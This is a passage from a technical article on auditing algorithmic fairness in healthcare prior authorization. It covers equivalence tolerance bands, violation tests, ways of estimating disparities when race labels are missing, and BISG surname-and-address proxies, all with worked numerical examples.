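Anterior's auditors avoided that mistake by calculating power for a five-point disparity they had chosen in advance. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) cites a warning that the criticism of observed power does not cover every power analysis done after data collection. But Hoenig and Heisey also object to using power at a chosen effect size to interpret a result. In their example, the observed effect is 2 and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is not significant. An effect of 4 is inside the interval, so the data do not rule it out, even though the test had 97 percent power to detect it.

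A rule that passes a model when the test is non-significant and the power is high can also fail a model because the auditor collected more data. Suppose a model's sample error rates are 6 percent for one group and 7 percent for another. With 1,000 cases per group, the difference is not significant and the power to detect a five-point difference is high, so the model passes. With 10,000 cases per group and the same error rates, the difference is significant and the model fails, even though the auditor can be more certain that the difference is small.

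Anterior's power rule can't cause these false passes, because a model must also satisfy the interval rule. The power rule can only block passes that the interval supports, and there is little reason to block them, since the interval already reflects the small sample. The race figures match 11 errors among 164 non-White patients and 55 among 756 White patients. If the true error rate were 7.3 percent for both groups, an audit of this size would satisfy the interval rule only about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent if the non-White rate were five points higher. Low power therefore made a pass unlikely, but a pass is still evidence against a five-point disparity.

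The conclusion should be based on the interval, which for the unadjusted comparison indicates a negligible disparity. But the interval only narrowly fit within the band. With the same number of errors on White patients, it would have extended outside the band if the system had made 10 errors on non-White patients instead of 11, or if it had made 13.

The auditors based their final conclusions on the adjusted comparisons, where the interval rule also gives an inconclusive result for race. That result depends on their use of 95 percent intervals. The 90 percent intervals of a standard equivalence test would be about a sixth narrower, and all three would probably just fit inside the band. When the auditors dropped requests with an unknown insurance type, the interval adjusted for guideline and socioeconomic status ran from −12.70 to 4.18, which is inconclusive at either confidence level.

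So "inconclusive" is a reasonable verdict on race, because the auditors had fixed their intervals in advance and the result changes with small changes in method. The power figure should be used to plan the next audit, not to justify this verdict.

A verdict near the edge of the equivalence band can change even when the data stay the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, a model that predicts employment had a gap of 3.9 points between men and women. The interval, from 3.2 to 4.6, was inside the ±5 band, so the model passed. When the researchers ran the same model in a less precise number format, which companies use to cut computing costs, the equivalence test's P value rose from 0.001 to 0.089 and the model no longer passed.

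### What the interval leaves out

Even an interval well inside the band reflects only sampling error in the comparison the auditor chose. Anterior's comparison has three further weaknesses.

The auditors combined all non-White patients because there were so few, but a merged group can hide opposite gaps. If 82 of the 164 were Black, with 9 errors, and 82 were Asian, with 2, their error rates would be 11.0 and 2.4 percent, but the merged rate would still be 6.7 percent. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how easily merging can hide a small group's failures. In its example, a system is allowed to fail on at most 5 percent of cases. It fails on 15 percent of cases from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, and on 2 percent of the rest. An overall audit of 400 cases certifies the system 85 percent of the time, and an audit of 1,600 cases almost always does. To certify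 each group separately, the auditor would need 31,200 cases.

The auditors also gave each group only an overall error rate, which can hide opposite gaps in needless escalations and wrong approvals.

The audit treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so it measures how often the system agrees with them. If a nurse and the system both needlessly escalate a request, the audit counts the system's decision as correct. This could happen if they misread the same kind of incomplete file, or if nurses saw the system's recommendation and were swayed by it. Huang and Hooker cite a 2024 experiment by Rhue in which people labelling emotions in faces were drawn towards an algorithm's biased scores, even after being warned about its fairness. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be biased. A larger sample would not fix this, but having a second nurse review some of the requests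 without seeing the recommendation or the first decision would provide at least a partial check.

The interval for race describes only the requests with a usable race label. The system erred on about 7.2 percent of those requests and 5.9 percent of the requests without one. That difference could be chance (P is about 0.12), but it could also mean that requests with a recorded race are harder. If 13 percent of non-White patients had labels, and the error rate were six percentage points higher for those without labels than for those with them, the true error rate for non-White patients would be about five points higher than the measured one. This bias alone would be as large as the tolerance band allows.

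### How to choose a tolerance band

Selvaraj and colleagues describe five percentage points as the smallest difference that matters in prior authorization, but they do not explain how they chose it. That is a wide margin for a system that errs about 6 percent of the time. With enough data, a system that erred on 6 percent of one group's requests and 10.9 percent of another's would pass, although the second group's error rate would be almost twice as high. If the second group made 50,000 requests a year, it would have about 2,450 more errors than it would at the first group's rate.

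The next table applies narrower bands to the unadjusted intervals from Anterior's audit.

| Band | Sex | Age | Socioeconomic status | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
| ±3 points | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Inconclusive |
| ±2 points | Negligible | Negligible | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| ±1 point | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

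The findings for sex and age are strong because they would hold under a much stricter standard, but the finding for race would not hold under even a slightly stricter one. With only 164 non-White patients, even an observed disparity of almost zero would have had a margin of about 4.4 points, so the race comparison could not have passed with a band much narrower than the one the auditors used. It is better to choose the band first, work out how many labelled cases it requires, and report an inconclusive result if there are too few. Otherwise, an auditor can easily be tempted to choose a band that the sample can satisfy.

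The width of the band should depend on the harm a mistake causes. A needless escalation of a cancer scan could delay treatment, so a one-point disparity might be too much. A needless escalation of a routine request that a nurse clears within the hour does less harm, so a wider band might be justified. The two kinds of mistake harm different people, so each should have its own band.

A band can be a difference, a ratio or both. Huang and Hooker take their limits from existing American standards: a price gap of 5 percent, from a draft Colorado insurance regulation, and the common rule that one group's rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. They require an insurer to meet both. A ratio is usually stricter for rare errors, provided the auditor applies it to errors rather than correct decisions. If one group's error rate is 6 percent, the 80 percent rule allows the other group at most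 7.5 percent. With error rates of 6 and 11 percent, the ratio of the error rates is 0.55, which fails, while the ratio of the shares of correct decisions (89 and 94 percent) is 0.95, which passes.

Earlier evidence can also help set the limit. Schmidt and colleagues explain that medical researchers often combine previous studies to estimate how much a treatment helps, then set the limit at a fraction of that benefit. They also describe one-sided limits, for when only harm in one direction matters. An auditor who cares only whether the model disadvantages the minority group could use one, but should declare this in advance, because choosing the direction after seeing the data makes the test easier to pass.

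Schmidt and colleagues call these limits a possible source of contention, which is a good reason to publish the argument for them. An insurer or software company gains from wide limits, so it would be better if a regulator or people from the groups concerned had a say in setting them. Huang and Hooker want auditors to set the limits and make every other choice before looking at the data.

### Certifying a violation and screening for one

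Regulators sometimes need to prove that a model is unfair instead of asking its maker to prove that it is fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops tests for this purpose. The auditor starts by assuming that the disparity is within the tolerance and declares a violation only if the data contradict that assumption. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and Zeng, also includes a version for disparities in either direction.

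A violation test is the opposite of an equivalence test, and an auditor can run both. If the model passes the equivalence test, the disparity is negligible. If the violation test rejects the model, there is a disparity that matters. If neither happens, the result is inconclusive. This is the usual outcome with little data, and the party that bears the burden of proof then loses.

Tang and colleagues distinguish certification from screening. Certification is for formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful, so the test limits the chance of one to at most 5 percent when the disparity is within the tolerance. Screening is for early warnings, where missing a real disparity is worse than a false alarm, so its tests are more likely to flag disparities near the edge of the tolerance.

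Certification and screening tests performed differently in simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups, about 38 people each, with a tolerance of a quarter of a standard deviation. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, the certification test caught 12 percent of the groups and the most sensitive screening test caught 46 percent. But when every group was exactly at the limit, the screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90 percent of audits, against 5 percent for the certification test. A screening alert is therefore a reason to investigate and should never be reported as a finding of unfairness.

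They also applied the tests to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The data covered 2,174 Black and White defendants who scored at least 5 out of 10, which the researchers treated as high risk. Black defendants in this group were more likely to reoffend than White ones, and the certification test put the gap at 2.5 percentage points or more with 90 percent confidence. This is a violation if the tolerance is one point, but the test did not certify a violation at a tolerance of three points. The second result does not show that the gap is under three points. An auditor would need an equivalence test to show that.

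Summary scores can hide the difference between an inconclusive result and no disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of a group's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. A group with an interval from 2 to 9 points scores 2. A group of ten people with an interval from −10 to 30 scores zero, and so does a group of 10,000 with an interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Averaged over many small groups, the score could be close to zero mainly because the audit had too little data. An auditor who uses it should also report how many of the zeros come from groups with inconclusive results.

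None of these tests solves the problem of missing labels. Tang and colleagues assume the auditor knows each person's group, and leave audits without that information to future research.

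## Using the labels that are recorded: sampling, pooling and imputation

As described earlier, a few dozen random phone calls can show who the unlabelled people are. A few hundred calls can also correct bias in the measured disparity, which thousands of existing records cannot do. In the invented example below, an insurer has recorded race for 30 percent of its 20,000 requests.

| | Labelled requests | Errors | Unlabelled requests | Errors | True error rate |
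|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,800 | 288 (6%) | 11,200 | 672 (6%) | 6% |
| Group B | 1,200 | 72 (6%) | 2,800 | 336 (12%) | 10.2% |

Complete-case analysis of the 6,000 labelled requests gives an estimated disparity of zero, with a 95 percent interval of about ±1.5 points, but the true disparity is 4.2 points.

Now suppose the auditor phones 400 people, 200 chosen at random from the 1,008 unlabelled requests the model got wrong and 200 from the 12,992 it got right. Group B makes up 67 of the first 200 and 38 of the second. The auditor has to weight these answers, because each person called about an error represents about 5 requests (1,008 ÷ 200) and each of the others about 65 (12,992 ÷ 200). That gives roughly 338 errors and 2,468 correct decisions for group B among the unlabelled requests. With the labelled requests included, group B has 410 errors in 4,006 requests, or 10.2 percent.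 The same calculation gives 6.0 percent for group A.

The interval now runs from about +1 to +7 points, which is twice as wide as before, but it contains the true value. If the auditor had picked the 400 people without regard to the model's errors, only about 29 of the calls would have gone to people the model got wrong, and the margin of error would have been about 5 points instead of 3.

### Oversampling and refusals

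The auditor can also call more people who probably belong to a small group. Suppose 2,000 unlabelled requests come from neighbourhoods where half the residents belong to the group, and 12,000 from neighbourhoods where 5 percent do. A random 400 calls would reach about 46 members. Splitting the calls evenly between the two areas would reach 110, of whom 100 would count for 10 requests each and 10 for 60 each. A standard approximation for how many equally weighted people such a sample is worth is

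effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which comes to about 56. So the gain is real but much smaller than 110 against 46 suggests, because ten people carry more than a third of the weight.

All of this assumes that people answer, or at least that refusals are unrelated to the model's errors. In the first example, if 80 percent of group A and half of group B answered, the estimated disparity would still be 3.8 points. But if the response rate were 40 percent among the group B patients the model had failed and 80 percent among everyone else, the estimate would fall to 0.3 points. That pattern is plausible because people who think they are likely to be rejected may be especially reluctant to disclose their group, as Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) warn in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*.

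Refusals can also undo oversampling. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, surveyed patients of the University of Florida's health system, paying $25 for each completed survey. They drew their sample so that half would be Black, but only 22.7 percent of the 414 patients they could analyse were, partly because Black patients responded less often and partly because fewer of them had the other records the study needed.

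### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

An auditor who can't contact anyone can weight the existing labels instead, as in the earlier example with two clinics. This is inverse-probability weighting. The auditor fits a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts from the records whether each case has a label. Each labelled case then gets a weight of 1 divided by its predicted chance of having one, and

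error rate of a group = (sum of the weights of its labelled errors) ÷ (sum of the weights of all its labelled cases)

*Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* illustrates what such a model would use. It covers 5,309 children treated for staph infections at two Atlanta hospitals, 30.3 percent of whom had no recorded ethnicity. Its counts imply that ethnicity was recorded for about 66 percent of children with public insurance and 78 percent of those with private insurance. If recording depended only on insurance, each labelled child with public insurance would count as 1.52 children and each with private insurance as 1.28. But the children with no recorded ethnicity also lived in poorer neighbourhoods, where the median household income was about $50,000, compared with $61,000 for the other children, so the model would need neighbourhood data as well.

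The prediction should also use whether the audited model made an error. In the earlier example, where nurses filled in race for 80 percent of escalated requests and 40 percent of the rest, the first group had 80 labelled escalations and 360 other labelled requests. Weights of 1.25 and 2.5 turn these into 100 and 900, which restores the true escalation rate of 10 percent. A prediction that ignored escalation would have left the bias in place.

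Weighting assumes that labels are missing at random given the variables in the prediction, which auditors can't confirm from the records. It also needs some labels from every kind of case. At the English independent provider where 99.92 percent of ethnicities were unknown, each recorded patient would count as about 1,250, so the result would be noisy and depend on a handful of people. Auditors can reduce this noise by using weights between equal weights and the full ones, but this adds some bias. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) applies this approach to training models and finds that it helps most when the minority sample is small and the training data differ sharply from the population the model will serve.

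### Partial pooling across groups

Even a representative set of labels may include very few people from some groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give the example of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Partial pooling is a compromise between reporting a rate for those six women alone and merging them with another group. The auditor combines each group's own rate with the average of all the groups, giving the average more weight when the group is small.

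One common version, empirical Bayes, uses

pooled estimate = average + w × (group's own rate − average)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance of a single case, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups. The auditor estimates τ² much as Lum and colleagues do, by subtracting sampling noise from the observed spread.

Suppose the average error rate is 6 percent, so σ² is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, so τ² is 0.0004. The model errs on 7 of a group's 50 cases, or 14 percent. Then w is 0.26 and the pooled estimate is 6 + 0.26 × 8, or 8.1 percent. With 1,000 cases and the same 14 percent, w would be 0.88 and the estimate 13.0 percent. (The same weight can be written as n ÷ (n + λ), where λ is σ²/τ², here 141. *MESD* (2026), a metric for comparing the stability of a model's explanations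 across groups, uses this form and treats λ as a setting.)

Shrinking reduces the large gaps that small groups often show by chance. But if the model really fails 14 percent of this group, pooling has reduced an eight-point gap to two, which would be well within a tolerance of ±5 points. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates gain accuracy by being biased, and that the bias can be large when the true values are far apart. The gain in accuracy is an average over all groups, so the estimate can still get worse for the group the audit is meant to find.

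More elaborate versions pool related groups instead of pulling every group towards one average. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, draws on data from Hispanic women of other ages and other women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression with a term for each race, age band and sex, a term for each exact combination, and a penalty that shrinks terms the data do not support. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the full data. Their method, empirical Bayes and a related older method were much more accurate than separate group rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained the truth about as often as they should.

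Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fit a statistical model of how risk scores are distributed for patients with and without the outcome, given their group and other characteristics, then simulate scores and calculate error rates from them. In one experiment, synthetic risk scores depended on combinations of race and age, and a statistical model without those combinations gave much worse estimates than separate group rates did. This is dangerous for an audit, since the audited model may fail older Black patients in particular. Miller and colleagues therefore test each statistical model on held-out data and go back to the separate rates if it predicts worse than a simple curve fitted within the group. Their intervals were slightly too narrow in their own tests, and those Herlihy and colleagues calculated with the same method were far too narrow.

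Pooling also makes the groups' estimates depend on each other, and Miller and colleagues note that this complicates estimating the difference between two groups. An auditor can still use pooled estimates to decide which groups to investigate first, but should report each group's own rate and case count beside them. Pooling does not correct biased labels.

### Imputing labels from other records

Imputation fills in missing labels with predictions. *RIDDLE* (2017) proposed predicting race and ethnicity from a patient's disease history. Simpler sources often recover few of the missing labels. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* found that using patients' preferred language in three New York emergency departments reduced the share with no race or ethnicity only from 9.7 to 8.6 percent.

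The Atlanta study compared four methods on the same children, using age, sex, insurance and neighbourhood census data. Logistic regression estimates a probability for each label. A random forest combines the votes of 500 decision trees. K-nearest neighbours assigns the most common label among the ten most similar children. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) predicts each incomplete variable from the others and draws a value at random. The researchers hid the labels of 554 children and compared the predictions with the hidden labels.

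The table shows the results for ethnicity. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the disparity an auditor would measure if a model erred on 12 percent of Hispanic children and 6 percent of the others, a true gap of 6 points.

| Method | Accuracy | Hispanic children identified | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 9 of 55 | 2.5 |
| Random forest | 90.4% | 18 of 55 | 2.7 |
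| K-nearest neighbours | 91.2% | 10 of 55 | 3.8 |
| MICE | 86.6% | 16 of 55 | 1.4 |

The accuracy figures look good mainly because 499 of the 554 children were not Hispanic. Calling every child non-Hispanic would also have been 90.1 percent accurate. The race predictions had the same weakness. The best methods were 84 percent accurate, but no method identified more than 2 of the 21 children who were neither Black nor White.

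The gap shrinks because each imputed group contains members of the other. The random forest labelled 34 children Hispanic, but only 18 of them were, so their average error rate is (18 × 12 + 16 × 6) ÷ 34, or 9.2 percent. The 520 it labelled non-Hispanic included 37 Hispanic children, which raises their rate to 6.4 percent. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of imputed Hispanic labels that are right + share of imputed non-Hispanic labels that are right − 1)

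This formula assumes that, within each true group, the audited model's errors are unrelated to the imputed label. If they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. For example, imputing ethnicity from neighbourhood can make a difference between hospitals look like an ethnic disparity.

The test may also make the methods look better than they are, because it used only children with complete records. The children whose ethnicity was actually missing lived in neighbourhoods that were 57 percent Black on average, compared with 35 percent for the rest. The researchers recommend using imputed labels to check how sensitive a finding is, not to make decisions about individual patients.

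**Multiple imputation.** Filling in each label once treats a guess as a fact, so the confidence interval comes out too narrow. Multiple imputation repeats the exercise. The auditor estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group, draws a label at random from those probabilities, and calculates the disparity. After doing this several times, each time allowing for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves, the auditor averages the results. The variance of the average is

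total variance = average variance within a data set + (1 + 1/M) × variance between data sets

where M is the number of data sets. Suppose five imputations give disparities of 2, 5, 3, 6 and 4 points, each with a standard error of 2. The average is 4, and the total variance is 4 + 1.2 × 2.5, or 7, so the standard error is about 2.6 instead of 2. The Atlanta researchers generated only one data set with MICE, because they were comparing predictions and not estimating a disparity, so their study does not test this benefit.

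Multiple imputation assumes that labels are missing at random, and the imputation model has to include the audited model's errors. Suppose 30 percent of labels are missing at random in every group, and the auditor fills them in by drawing from the overall mix of groups. A true gap of 6 points then shrinks to about 4.2, because the imputed labels are unrelated to the errors. More imputations would not help, because they would all be drawn without using the errors.

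### Reading labels out of clinical notes

Language models have become good at finding mentions of social circumstances in doctors' notes. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) tested seven OpenAI models on 226 passages from notes at Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system. The models had to identify mentions of topics such as finances, housing, employment and insurance. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 0.89, and combining models with hand-written rules raised it to 0.92. F1 is a kind of average of precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found), and is high only if both are high.

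Results are far worse on whole patients than on selected passages. The Florida researchers' own tool, SODA, had previously scored above 0.90 on passages marked up by experts. They ran it over all of each patient's notes for a year and compared its findings with the patients' answers to the confidential survey. SODA identified 29 of the 177 patients who said they had trouble affording basics, none of the 22 with unstable housing and none of the 53 without reliable transport.

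The main difference is probably in what the two studies tested. The Boston study used rules to pick out passages likely to mention social circumstances, so it gives little information about patients whose notes never raise the subject. In the Florida comparison, those patients count as misses. The Florida comparison also depends on what patients are willing to say. When the same 414 people filled in the hospital's own questionnaire, 249 reported money trouble, and the two surveys agreed on this question for only 45 percent of patients.

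An auditor could not use the Florida labels to measure a disparity by income. Half of the 58 patients SODA flagged for money trouble reported none in the research survey, while 42 percent of those it did not flag reported some. By the formula above, a true gap of 6 points would appear as 0.5 points. Part of the problem is that the researchers counted patients as having no money trouble if their notes didn't mention any, whereas an auditor should treat those patients as unlabelled.

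High overall coverage can also hide poor extraction of the variables an audit needs. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* used a model to find at least one social circumstance in the notes of 95.8 percent of patients, while diagnosis codes recorded one for only 2.8 percent. The model did well on topics such as tobacco use and marital status, but worse on income, education, housing and employment status, which an audit by socioeconomic status needs most.

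Accuracy can also differ by race, which would distort comparisons between groups even if overall accuracy were high. The evidence is thin. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a small LLaMA model that extracted symptoms from notes had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, while a much larger LLaMA model performed consistently across racial groups. Some of the groups were too small for firm conclusions. These studies extracted social circumstances or symptoms, not race, so they don't measure how well a model would recover a patient's race. Recovery may be limited more by the notes than by the model, since Anterior's documents gave a usable race for only 13 percent of requests.

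### Estimating group shares without labelling anyone

Imputation assigns a group to each person, but an audit needs only totals. Quantification directly estimates the share of a set of people who belong to a group. Fabris and colleagues use it to estimate a disparity in approval rates.

A group's approval rate is its number of approved requests divided by all its requests. The auditor knows how many requests the model approved and escalated, so the only unknowns are the group's share of each pile:

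approval rate of B = (B's share of approvals × approvals) ÷ (B's share of approvals × approvals + B's share of escalations × escalations)

Suppose the model approves 600 requests and escalates 400, and group B accounts for an estimated 15 percent of the approvals and 25 percent of the escalations. Then group B has 90 approvals and 100 escalations, an approval rate of 47 percent. Group A has 510 approvals and 300 escalations, a rate of 63 percent, so the estimated disparity is about 16 percentage points. This estimate is sensitive to the shares. If group B's share of approvals were 20 percent instead of 15, the disparity would be only about 7 points.

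The same reasoning works for error rates if the auditor sorts the requests into errors and correct decisions. The follow-up calls in the first example used this method, except that the auditor found the shares by asking.

To estimate the group shares without asking people which group they belong to, the auditor needs a small auxiliary set of people whose groups are known. The auditor runs the audited model on this set, then trains one estimator on the people it approves and another on the rest. The auditor then applies the first estimator to the approved unlabelled requests and the second to the others.

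The obvious estimator predicts each person's group and counts the predictions, but it carries over the predictor's mistakes. A better one corrects the count. If a predictor flags 60 percent of group B and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else, and it flags 30 percent of a pile, then

true share = (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 40 percent

A third method, SLD, averages people's predicted probabilities of belonging to a group to estimate the group's share, adjusts each probability to fit that share, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Both corrections assume that each group's share may differ from its share in the auxiliary set, but that its members' characteristics are distributed the same way.

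Fabris and colleagues ran more than 700,000 estimates of disparity on three data sets: the 1994 census data and Taiwanese credit-card records, where they compared groups by sex, and the COMPAS defendants, where they compared groups by race. In one test they varied the group's share in one of the two piles from 0 to 100 percent, so that it differed from the auxiliary set. In another they kept the mix the same and varied the size of the auxiliary set from 1,000 people upwards. The table shows the average error in the estimated disparity, in percentage points.

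| Method | Mix changed: census | COMPAS | Credit cards | Mix unchanged: census | COMPAS | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count predictions | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Corrected count | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Assume the auxiliary set's shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

SLD was the most accurate of these methods when the mix changed, but its errors were still far too large for an audit with a tolerance of five points. The changes were extreme, so errors in a real audit might be smaller. When the mix did not change, assuming that the auxiliary set's shares applied to everyone was more accurate than all the more complex methods in the table. The corrected count did badly with small auxiliary sets because it has to estimate the predictor's two flagging rates from few people. An auditor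 therefore has little need for quantification if a representative auxiliary set is available, and will get only a rough answer from it otherwise.

Quantification has a privacy advantage. In a separate experiment, two of the methods estimated disparities precisely but predicted individuals' groups poorly, so a company would have less opportunity to misuse the results.

### When the outcome is missing instead

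Some audits have the opposite problem, where everyone's group is recorded but the correct answer is known for only a few cases because experts have to review each one. Gao and Gronsbell (2026) address this in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, where they audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. Race was available for all patients, but only 872 had an expert diagnosis and 28,766 did not.

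Their method, Infairness, uses the reviewed patients to fit a separate regression for each racial group, predicting the diagnosis from the model's score and facts such as age and insurance. It then predicts the diagnosis of every unreviewed patient and calculates the error rates from those predictions. Because the regression always includes the model's score and decision, the estimated disparity approaches the true one as the data grow, even if the regression is otherwise wrong. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated disparities between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5 percent, about as much as 77 percent more expert reviews would have. The disparities were not statistically significant with or without it.

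An earlier semi-supervised method relies on stronger assumptions. In a simulation that violated them, its 95 percent intervals contained the true disparity only about 70 percent of the time with 400 reviewed cases. With 1,000 cases, coverage fell below 40 percent because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Gao and Gronsbell assume the reviewed cases are a random sample, and say an auditor would otherwise need inverse-probability weighting or a similar correction. Their method would not have helped Anterior's auditors, who had a nurse's decision for every request but usable race data for only 920. An auditor who lacks both could draw one random sample, then have a nurse review each file and ask each patient's race.

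## Inferring race from names and addresses

An auditor who has few group labels and can't contact anyone usually still has everybody's name and address. In the United States these carry information about race, because many surnames are much more common in one group than in others and many neighbourhoods are segregated. A proxy is information used to estimate a missing group label. A proxy audit can include almost every case, so it avoids the bias of complete-case analysis. But the auditor is never certain of anyone's group, and this uncertainty can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

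### How BISG works

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) turns a surname and an address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, developed it for health plans that needed to look for disparities but lacked their members' race, and checked it on 1,921,133 members of a national plan. For a person with surname s who lives in place g, the formula is

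P(race r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the same product summed over all races)

P(r | s), which comes from a census table, is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r. P(g | r) is the share of all members of race r in the country who live in that place.

R-bloggers' *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) uses a customer called Mary Johnson. Nationally, 34.41 percent of Johnsons are Black and 54.38 percent are White, which leaves 11.21 percent for everyone else. Suppose she lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 5 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 of every 100,000 White Americans and 2 of every 100,000 other Americans. (These three figures are invented.) The products are

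Black: 0.3441 × 5 = 1.72

White: 0.5438 × 1 = 0.54

Everyone else: 0.1121 × 2 = 0.22

Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 69, 22 and 9 percent. Her surname alone suggested that she was White, but her address reversed that.

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies each product by the share of people of that race who have her first name. If the name were twice as common among White people as in the other two groups, her probabilities would become 57 percent Black, 36 percent White and 7 percent other.

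BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where this fails. The census category "Asian" includes people with Indian, Chinese, Korean and other backgrounds, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. An Asian American named Gupta is therefore more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The error can affect people of any race. In a suburb where nearly all the Asian residents have Indian families, BISG would raise the probability that a man named Lee is Asian, although few of those residents would have that surname.

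BISG's assumption that surname and location are independent within each racial group also fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) corrects some of the resulting error by adjusting the probabilities to match known totals.

The inputs have errors too. The census undercounts some minority groups, adds noise to protect privacy and goes out of date as people move. If it counted no Black residents in a block, BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Black, whatever their surname. BISG will probably misidentify a White woman as Hispanic if she takes her Hispanic husband's surname. The tables also describe the whole country, while an insurer's members may have a different racial mix. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to use the racial mix of the population they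 are studying if they know it. These problems would get worse if the 2030 census dropped its race question, as the administration has proposed.

### How accurate the probabilities are

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million licensed drivers in North Carolina's voter register, which records the race that voters report. They assigned each voter to the most probable group. The labels were right for 81 percent of voters, but accuracy varied greatly by group.

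| Group | Voters | Share of the group labelled correctly | Share of the group's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| Black | 433,825 | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 56.9% | 66.7% |
| All others | 54,639 | 13.4% | 20.0% |

Xin and colleagues report the last column as accuracy, which overstates how well BIFSG identifies Black voters. BIFSG labelled about 140,000 Black voters as White and 82,000 White voters as Black, so it undercounted Black voters by 12 percent.

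Gosciak and colleagues used a different accuracy measure, AUROC, on their primary care data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing would score 50 percent. BIFSG's AUROC was 93.6 percent for Hispanic patients and 67.5 percent for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

Newer methods add other information or use machine learning. Xin and colleagues feed BISG's results and neighbourhood income data into a random forest to correct systematic errors. Researchers have also asked large language models to guess race from names. These models can attempt names too rare for the census table, which lists only surnames held by at least 100 people. But their guesses are not tied to population counts, so an auditor would have to test them on people whose race is known. Public voter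 files are the obvious test data, but a model may have seen them in training, which would make it look more accurate than it is on an insurer's members.

### From probabilities to a disparity

An auditor can use the probabilities in two common ways. The first, the threshold estimator, assigns each person to a group if the probability of that group exceeds a cut-off, such as 50 or 80 percent, and drops everyone else. It then compares the groups as if these assignments were correct. A common variant, used by Xin and colleagues, assigns everyone to their most likely group.

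The weighted estimator counts each person fractionally in every group:

error rate of group B = (sum of P(B) over the cases the model got wrong) ÷ (sum of P(B) over all cases)

Mary Johnson would count as 0.69 of a person in the Black group and 0.22 of a person in the White group. If the model made a mistake on her case, the audit would add 0.69 of an error to the Black group's total.

A hypothetical city shows how the two compare. Its north side has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and its south side has 200 from A and 800 from B. The auditor knows only where people live, so the auditor assigns everyone in the north an 80 percent probability of being in A and everyone in the south an 80 percent probability of being in B. This proxy is perfectly calibrated, meaning that exactly 80 percent of the people assigned an 80 percent probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.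 The table gives three invented patterns of error.

| What the model's errors depend on | Error rates in the north (A, B) | Error rates in the south (A, B) | True disparity (B minus A) | Threshold | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 5%, 5% | 10%, 10% | 3 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Group only | 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | 5 points | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| Both, with B doing better than its neighbours | 6%, 2% | 10%, 6% | −1.6 points | +1.6 points | +1.0 points |

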